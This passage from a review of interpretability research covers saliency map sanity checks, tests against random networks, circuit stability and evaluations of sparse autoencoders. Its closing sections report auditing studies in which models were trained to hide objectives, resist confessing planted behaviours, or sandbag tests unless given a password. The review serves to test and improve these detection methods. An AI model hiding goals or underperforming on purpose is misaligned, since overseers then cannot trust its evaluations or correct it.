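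Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. They found that its output looked strikingly similar to Guided Backprop's maps, and traced part of the resemblance to the structure of image networks. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby neurons are active. That pattern is the same throughout a plain area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the weights are random.

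### Why the failing methods agreed

The failing methods came from several groups, and later work found common causes for their agreement. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that Guided Backprop and an earlier method, DeconvNet, partly reconstruct the image, in a way unrelated to the network's decisions. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight methods that use modified rules for working backward through a network. For all except DeepLIFT, the maps did not depend on the weights of the later layers, which distinguish "cat" from "dog".

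Some of these methods, including a popular version of LRP, pass back only positive relevance. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix. As in Dong's theory of task vectors, a rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same vector, so the starting point affects only the size of the result. For example, suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. After five layers, relevance that started entirely on the "cat" neuron is split 0.5002 to 0.4998, and relevance that started entirely on the "dog" neuron is split 0.4998 to 0.5002. Sixt and colleagues found the same effect in a real network. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical.

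ε-LRP does not have this problem, because it keeps negative relevance. So "LRP" covers both a method that amounts to gradient times input and one that ignores the last layers, and a report that LRP agreed with something else means little until one knows which rule the researchers used.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give a single account of Guided Backprop, its variant RectGrad, the positive version of LRP and the related Deep Taylor Decomposition. All four methods filter out certain negative terms during the backward pass, which makes the map more like the input image. Zheng and colleagues prove that for a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, the map is approximately the image itself. They argue that a map still shows which input information the network passes on, though not how much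 each pixel counts towards the answer. The four methods have separate justifications, but they agreed because they share this filtering step, and a fifth method with the same step would have agreed too.

### What the randomization tests can and cannot show

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task can make a good method fail a sanity check. When the image is a white digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a correct map of the trained network may look like the map of a random one.

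They therefore designed tasks in which the right map is known and differs from the obvious one. In one task, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a certain group. Guided Backprop highlighted mainly the espresso when the espresso determined the label. It highlighted both halves when applied to a random network or to one not trained for this task. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed this test and several like it.

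This shows that Guided Backprop can be sensitive to training, although the 2018 results could easily suggest otherwise, but not that it explains a network's final decision. Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks so that the early layers of trained and random networks would differ, whereas Sixt and colleagues had found insensitivity to the later layers. Both results can be right if Guided Backprop reflects what the early layers respond to but not how the last layers use it. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a network with a method that is insensitive to it, but they doubt that the test is demanding enough to distinguish between the remaining methods.

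Binder, Weber and colleagues went further in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Several of them had helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but their arguments can be checked. They proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps hardly resemble each other. The test therefore favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient. They also noted that randomizing only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output before or after randomization, and an accurate map should leave it dark both times. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomizing one layer may even leave the output largely unchanged.

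Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with a second test, in which they blurred the regions a map marked as important and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient methods, which reversed the ranking from the weight test. Zheng and colleagues also expect this result, because maps that follow the input tend to mark regions the network needs.

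These objections are serious for anyone using the tests to rank methods, since a high score can come from noise. They are a weaker defense of a map that stays the same when every weight is random and the network's answers have changed completely. For agreement between teams, the test only needs to show whether the teams' maps would also have matched on untrained networks. If they would have, the match can't reflect what the networks learned in training. The test also has to use the same kind of data the teams used. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text.

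### Dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the scans with methods that were standard at the time. They found spots whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions, because they had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem on a larger scale. The paper collects reports of plausible explanations for random networks from almost every family of methods:

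- saliency maps and other methods that score parts of the input
- probes
- sparse autoencoders
- circuit discovery, which looks for a small set of connections that carries out a task
- causal abstraction, which matches the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network.

The last two matter most, because researchers turned to causal methods partly to avoid the faults of the others. When two teams agree on a circuit, their agreement may still come from the method, even if both intervened on the network.

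As a remedy, the paper proposes an ordinary hypothesis test with random networks as the comparison. A team runs its whole procedure on the trained network and gets a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy. It then runs the same procedure on $B$ randomized networks, which gives scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \geq T}{B + 1} .$$

If three out of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, just under the usual limit of 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

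In BERT, a probe for whether a film review is positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish it at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of the model. Random layers still give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words are favourable. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on random versions only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in each word's representation before the first layer.

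In a third experiment, probes predicted the location of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word representations that enter the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through layers with random weights lowered the figure to about 38%. The trained layers instead raised it slightly, and by the last layer it was clearly higher than with random weights. So the model learns something about geography in its layers, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Two teams that probed the last layer and compared their results only with guessing would both have reported a strong map of the world, although most of it was already present in the input to the first layer.

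The comparison has to remove only what the claim is about. The geography test kept the trained word representations and randomized only the layers, because the question was what the layers add. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compares each network with five untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations. A concept counts only if it scores above 95% of these comparison networks. The study rejects the simpler option of shuffling a concept's values across positions. Even an untrained network computes many smooth functions, and shuffling destroys smoothness, so every smooth concept passes. Two teams that both relied on shuffling would have agreed on all the smooth concepts.

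*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls its test a low bar, mainly because several incompatible explanations may pass it. In the paper's small example, an input $X$ is either 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only $A$ reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one with only $B$. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. To tell either circuit apart from the full network, a researcher has to set a component by hand. If $X$ is 0 and the researcher sets $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ outputs 0.

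This can make both disagreement and agreement misleading. If one team reports $A$ and another reports $B$, they seem to disagree, although each has found a sufficient route. If both report $A$ because their software lists components in the same order and stops at the first that works, they agree perfectly but miss $B$, which is half of the mechanism. A test against random networks would catch neither problem, because $A$ does carry the signal.

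The paper also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and studies of whether explanations help people. The first exemption is reasonable, but if two teams arrived at a method while exploring, their agreement is evidence that the idea is worth trying and little more.

### Circuits that change with the data

A method can pass a test against random networks and still give a different answer each time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary when the network stays the same. Exact activation patching is too slow to run on every connection in a large model, so researchers often estimate its effect. The usual shortcut, edge attribution patching, multiplies a gradient by a difference in activations, and a refined version uses integrated gradients. Both apply the old saliency formulas inside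 the network, so the circuits they produce share some of their error.

The team studied three language models on three standard tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and used each one to search for a circuit. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits that share none score 0. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average of 0.80.

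Changing the method's settings could matter much more. In a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights, two settings of the same method produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections for a task about choosing a later year. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so they were about equally good by that measure. But they had only three connections in common, based on the reported overlap of 0.086. If two teams had each published one of these circuits with its error rate, the similar rates would have looked like a replication.

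Some of the variation comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, each connection's effect still typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. Using the shortcut increased the relative variation further. The team did not test other families of circuit-finding methods as thoroughly. Its overlap score also weights every connection equally, so the circuits may share a stable core even though their other connections change.

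Such figures help in judging agreement between teams. If a method's own reruns overlap by 0.56, an overlap of 0.5 between two teams is about the most one could expect, and an overlap of 0.95 is a reason to check whether they shared data or settings. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets exceeds 0.8. That is a sensible minimum, but stability alone would not have exposed the problem with saliency maps, because an edge detector gives exactly the same picture every time. A team therefore also needs to report the comparison with random networks.

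## Comparing a convergence with later tests: sparse autoencoders

Researchers have now put sparse autoencoders through both of these checks, reruns and comparisons with random networks, and through several tests of their usefulness. The results show how strongly the 2023 agreement between Huben's team and Anthropic supported each of the five claims: that the idea is worth trying, that the output repeats, that it depends on what the network learned, that it identifies causes, and that the method beats simpler baselines.

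### Why readable features looked like success

An SAE rebuilds activations $h$ as a sum of feature directions $d_j$, each multiplied by how active that feature is (plus a constant):

$$\hat{h} = \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

Training penalises both reconstruction error and total activity, $\|z\|_1$. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Developers also fix the length of the directions. Otherwise, the SAE could double every $d_j$ and halve every $z_j$, which would halve the penalty without making the features sparser. Many newer SAEs control the number of active features more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ most active features for each input, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

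Neither term of the objective rewards features that a person can understand, yet two laboratories found readable features. The SAEs could have found the network's own concepts, but sparsity could also explain the result. Most words and topics are rare in text, so a direction that is active on few inputs has a good chance of matching one of them, whether or not the network uses that direction.

The weakest of the five claims held up easily. Researchers later trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. This work mainly shows enthusiasm for the method, but it also gave other teams the materials to test it properly.

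### Retraining the same autoencoder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

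In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between training runs, compared with 42% in an SAE with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Researchers therefore can't tell from reading a feature whether it would appear in a second run.

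The overlap rose with longer training and fell as SAEs grew. It was also higher for SAEs with the older penalty on total activity, the kind both teams used in 2023, than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier studies in which smaller SAEs of the older kind, trained on GPT-2, shared more than 90% of their features. The original results may have been more repeatable than the 30% figure suggests, and the problem may have grown as researchers scaled the method up.

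Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers can fix much of this. They want every SAE study to report a consistency score, the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing $M$ of the $n$ features from two runs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, b_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|} .$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the decoder directions from the two runs. With suitable training, TopK SAEs on a language model's activations reached 0.80. Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem from sparse coding. Suppose two SAEs perfectly reconstruct the same data with at most $k$ active features at a time, and different sets of feature activities always produce different activations. If the data also cover enough combinations of features, both SAEs must have learned the same features. The theorem describes an ideal case, since real SAEs never reconstruct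 perfectly.

An average of 0.80 is compatible with many unshared features. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of the features would fall below Paulo and Belrose's threshold. The two papers do conflict over which design is more stable. On artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, Song and colleagues' TopK SAE scored 0.97 for matching the true features, and the older kind scored 0.63. Paulo and Belrose found the older kind more stable on a real model.

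Barez and colleagues say in their survey that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds, although frequent and clear ones tend to be stable. They advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the network's true features. The agreement in 2023 could hardly have revealed this problem, because the two teams studied different models, so a mismatch between individual features would not have been surprising.

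### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The paper's earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, was less cautious. They compared each trained model with several random versions. In one, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, and in another they used the model as it was before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, so that no feature could respond to a word consistently.

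A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE, then used the label to judge which marked words in a passage activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. But features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific words at every depth, while those in the trained networks became less tied to particular words in the later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. The SAEs had picked up a difference due to training that the readability score did not reflect.

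The readability score was probably more trustworthy for the small models that Anthropic and Huben's team studied than for the large models others later applied it to. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2023 comparison had also distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. Huben's team had worked mainly with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

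Some measures do separate trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports how strongly each feature going into a part of the network affects each feature coming out. Fewer of these connections mattered in trained networks than in random ones, even with ordinary SAEs, and the gap was wider with SAEs trained to keep the connections few. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models, where SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way that words are, so a random network can't simply pass them along from the input.

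### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE instead. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder directions in another. In a third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

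| Version of the SAE | Variation in activations explained | Accuracy using one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second column shows scores for classifying texts, for example by sentiment, using only the single most useful feature. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score tests whether changing features can make the model's output place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak. It averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

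Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 for classification and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But those two baseline scores come from different versions. The random decoder that did best at classification got only 0.55 for editing, and an edit that changed nothing at all would get about 0.5. The version that edited well is also less random than it sounds. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02. Now take a starting direction $w_0$ at right angles to some true feature $f$, both of length 1. The direction

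$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

still respects the limit, yet its cosine with $f$ is 0.6, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Over three runs of each version, on three layers of two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. So SAEs usually beat random baselines, though often by less than their supporters would have expected. Readability hardly distinguished them at all. Labels for the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and labels for the near-random one 0.88.

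The same paper's test on artificial data is more damaging. The researchers packed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3. The task was solvable, because the fourth design, a TopK SAE, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the three designs recovered 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. Earlier tests of this kind, including Conjecture's in 2022, had typically used about two features per dimension instead of 32. The successful replication of Conjecture's experiment in June 2023 had therefore confirmed that the method worked in an easy case.

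### Steering a model with SAE features

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods of detecting a concept and of steering a model towards it. The tests covered two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer drawn from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. A method's detection score is the chance that it ranks a random passage containing the concept above a random passage without it.

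For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

taken as 0 if any rating is 0. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge fluently but ignores the question therefore earns nothing.

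| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

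When labelled examples were used to choose the feature, as they were in most of the rival methods, SAEs detected concepts nearly as well as those methods. Steering did not improve, so a feature that reliably indicates a concept may still be poor at producing it. The detection test also looks fairly easy, since simple word counts scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published labels are often shallow and lean towards single words, which explains part of the SAEs' poor results.

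Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took up that last point. They labelled features with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature, they measured the share of words in a post that activated it and found the tag it predicted best. They then used a score from Arad and colleagues (2025) to remove features with little apparent effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. With the steering strength tuned for each feature, SAEs came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several sites but remained below prompting. Removing the filter for effects on the output made little difference, so a feature's activity alone predicted its effects fairly well.

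This is evidence that some SAE features cause behaviour, but it doesn't overturn AxBench. When Jørgensen and Hansen sampled 100 features at random and used the published labels, they got roughly the same low score as Wu and colleagues. AxBench measures how typical labelled features perform, while the newer result is for the best-matched ones. The comparison with LoRA is also generous to SAEs, because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's concepts rather than the simpler Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on those tags, and LoRA might have too.

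### Competing with ordinary classifiers

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features make better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each task, they took five standard classifiers that work on raw activations, picked the one that did best on validation data, and scored it on new data. They then repeated this with SAE-based classifiers added to the options and checked whether the score rose. This design prevents the common self-deception of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test data.

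With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, because a few meaningful features should then be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. They found no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, such as by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression.

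Some early results had looked better for SAEs. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels report that combining SAE features across all the words of a text raised the share of tasks on which SAEs beat the baseline from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% once they gave the baseline access to all the words too. SAE features also exposed faults in datasets, such as ungrammatical sentences marked as grammatical, but they found the same faults when they looked more closely at ordinary probes. They still found SAEs considerably more convenient for this because tools for browsing SAE features already existed.

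Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, using test prompts unlike those in the training data. The linear probes, which take little compute, worked very well, and the SAEs did worse. Partly as a result, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

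### Objections to the negative results

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who has used SAEs to remove bias from classifiers, replied that experiments of this kind don't test the main claims about SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features, a probe using only a few of them might not generalize better than one using everything. An SAE can't add information to the activations, and it loses some. A linear probe trained on labelled examples is also designed for this task, whereas an SAE is meant to find concepts nobody has labelled.

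One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the harmful-intent test was only part of the reason for the change. Attempts at other tasks had failed, and SAEs had shown other faults, such as missing features. The researcher would also have been satisfied with SAEs that performed nearly as well as linear probes, and took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concept. That inference is fair if harmful intent is a concept the model uses. But if the model uses a slightly different category, an SAE could represent that category accurately and still detect harmful intent less well than a probe.

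SAEs have helped with some tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues list three studies from 2024 in which SAEs helped remove bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled data were scarce. Marks gives the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. Researchers could identify the SAE features related to gender and switch them off without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks takes this to mean that the task was easier than expected, but still thinks the approach could work where no such shortcut exists.

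This leaves discovery as the most promising use of SAEs, and several of the critics accept it. Barez and colleagues similarly say SAEs were designed for exploring which features exist, and suggest supervised methods for researchers who already know which concept they want.

### What the agreement of 2023 predicted

| Claim | What the two teams had checked | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Worth trying | Both had promising results | Supported |
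| Repeatable | Their agreement did not test this | Partly, and less so for larger SAEs |
| Depends on training | Anthropic compared a shuffled model | Yes, but readability scores often fail to show it |
| Identifies causes | Both intervened on selected features | True of some features, weak for typical ones |
| Beats baselines | Both compared SAEs with single neurons, and one with other decompositions | Seldom, when the concept is known in advance |

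The agreement best predicted that anyone who trained an SAE on a language model would find readable features. But SAEs trained on random networks also gave readable features, and features that no second run reproduced were readable too, so readability was a poor basis for the stronger claims. The two teams' interventions correctly predicted that some features would influence the output, but they gave little idea how a typical feature would behave, because both teams had picked features that were easy to study.

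The two teams showed that SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons, and later work has not overturned this. Neither team compared SAEs with a prompt or a classifier trained on labelled examples, so their results did not address how useful SAEs were. Their tests were sound for the particular models they studied. The disappointment came mostly from expecting the teams' agreement to extend to larger models and practical tasks.

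### The critics' own convergence

Between January and March 2025, Wu's team, Kantamneni's team and DeepMind all reported that SAEs performed worse than simpler methods. This agreement deserves the same scrutiny as the 2023 agreement, and the three reports were not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both Kantamneni's probing study and DeepMind's report, and Wu's team thanks Nanda for suggestions on selecting SAE features.

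The critical studies also shared materials, since AxBench and the probing study both relied on Gemma Scope. DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection had started from the same random seed. If those SAEs happened to be poor, both studies' results would have suffered. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs trained by another group. Bad labels are a serious alternative explanation for AxBench's steering results, but they can't explain the main probing results, because those experiments didn't use feature labels.

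Wishful thinking is also an unlikely explanation. DeepMind had built Gemma Scope, and Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Their procedure may have slightly favoured the baselines, since they looked for a stronger one whenever an SAE seemed to be ahead. More work on the SAE can also improve its results, as Jørgensen and Hansen showed by changing how they chose features. Still, these tests could easily have come out in favour of SAEs, so their results are better evidence than a readability score that random networks also pass.

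The three studies all start from a concept somebody has already named. They would have produced the same results if SAEs were excellent at finding unexpected concepts but mediocre at detecting familiar ones. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence that current SAEs are seldom the best tool for detecting or steering a known concept, but weak evidence about how well SAEs discover new ones. A fourth study of known concepts on Gemma 2 would add little to either conclusion.

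Heap's and Korznikov's teams also agree, though Heap's team randomized the language model and Korznikov's randomized the SAE. Korznikov's team used trained language models, so an oddity of random ones can't explain its result. Together the two studies make a good case that automated readability scores are a poor test of what an SAE has learned. They don't show that SAEs learn nothing, and both teams say they are criticizing the measures.

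## Arranging independent tests whose agreement would count

The teams that praised SAEs and the teams that criticised them planned their studies separately, so readers had to work out afterwards what the agreement was worth. Researchers can do most of that work in advance if they settle five things before anyone sees a result:

1. A precise claim, and a result that would count against it. Otherwise teams can describe almost any outcome as support.
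2. Separate teams that can't see one another's work, and an outsider who collects their answers.
3. Models and tools that differ in whatever the known rival explanations depend on.
4. A known answer where possible, including some cases in which there is nothing to find.
5. A commitment to publish every outcome.

Psychology's multi-laboratory replications had a fixed protocol and analysis, but no known answer to check the results against. Interpretability researchers can often create a known answer by planting something in a model.

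### Fixing the claim

Two teams can both report that a circuit is faithful to a model and still have measured different things. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that a team first write down the quantity it wants to estimate:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D,\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,] .$$

Here $X$ is an input from a stated collection $D$, $I$ is an intervention that the team picks by a stated rule $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the interventions swap each part of a proposed explanation with probability $p$. One team tests the explanation under mild disturbance, with $p = 0.1$, and another tests it under severe disturbance, with $p = 0.5$. If both get good scores, they have confirmed two different claims.

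The team also states what score would be good enough and how many tests it will run. To estimate $\theta$ within a margin $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, a standard bound requires

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} .$$

Estimating a score to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 tests, but only if the team chooses that number beforehand. If it checks after every test and stops when the result looks good, the simplest calculation that remains valid requires about 4,200. In experiments, a refined version in Asiaee's paper reduced the number of tests needed for such checking by a factor of 10 to 30. These methods make the estimate precise, but they don't correct a bad score, such as a readability measure that random networks also pass.

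### Blind searches for planted behaviour

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and hide it. Four teams that did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded. A scoring program that gives every feature a high score could not have led three teams to the planted objective, and it is very unlikely that all three guessed it by luck. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that auditors can find an objective of this kind in a model trained this way.

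The game is weaker evidence for any particular method, because a team may succeed by talking to the model or by looking inside it, and we cannot tell which from the number of successful teams. The paper itself introduced a technique that needs no access to activations, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message. This may reveal things the model hides when it speaks as the assistant. The game also had no harmless models, so it could not measure false alarms.

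Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools in *AuditBench* by giving the same auditor different sets of them. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

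| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's answer begins, with the helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of model. Other tools that use activations helped only for some ways of planting the behaviour. The five tools of this type raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models that learned it from sample conversations. If several teams had all worked on document-trained models, they might have agreed that looking inside helps, partly because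 of how those models were made.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models to the game. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Some sandbagged, meaning that they performed worse on tests than they could, unless the prompt contained a password. The others were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers, and a referee kept the teams separate. Under rules fixed beforehand, the blue team would win if it assigned at least 90% confidence in sandbagging to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every harmless model, and gave understandable evidence for each accusation.

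The blue team lost, classifying one model correctly after 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes. It wrongly accused all three harmless models and missed a sandbagger. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, it could also retrain the models, and it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too.

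Taylor and colleagues call the blue team's score of two out of five worse than chance, but with so few models, someone tossing a coin for each would get two or fewer right half the time. The game shows that harmless oddities can mislead auditors, but not how often. A second, independent blue team would have helped show whether the same oddities mislead other auditors. The researchers tried SAEs and several other techniques after the game, when they knew the answers, and they warn that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

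### Known answers without planting

Behaviours that researchers plant in a model may be easier to find than those it acquires in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to establish correct answers to questions about acquired behaviours. An AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies to ordinary prompts, edits the prompts and measures what changes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. Researchers can now ask anyone whether renaming the parameters would change the behaviour, and check the reply against this result.

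Karvonen and colleagues put such questions to a second AI model, which saw the conversation and in some runs could also use an interpretability tool. They tested SAEs and two newer tools that describe activations in words. All three had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier work, but none improved the second model's predictions for either of two target models. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool's outputs explicitly described the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

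The result was the same with predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a weakness in one predictor is unlikely to explain it. But all three worked with the same kinds of tools and the same questions, so they are not three separate studies. The test also excluded steering and activation patching, because a predictor that can intervene could approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result. The test therefore provides no evidence about those methods.

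Sam Marks co-wrote all four studies, from the 2025 game to Karvonen's, so they belong to one line of research. This matters less than it did for the SAE papers, because the correct answers did not depend on anyone's judgment of what looks meaningful. Karvonen had also led development of one of the tools that failed, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain that result.

### One method, several organizations

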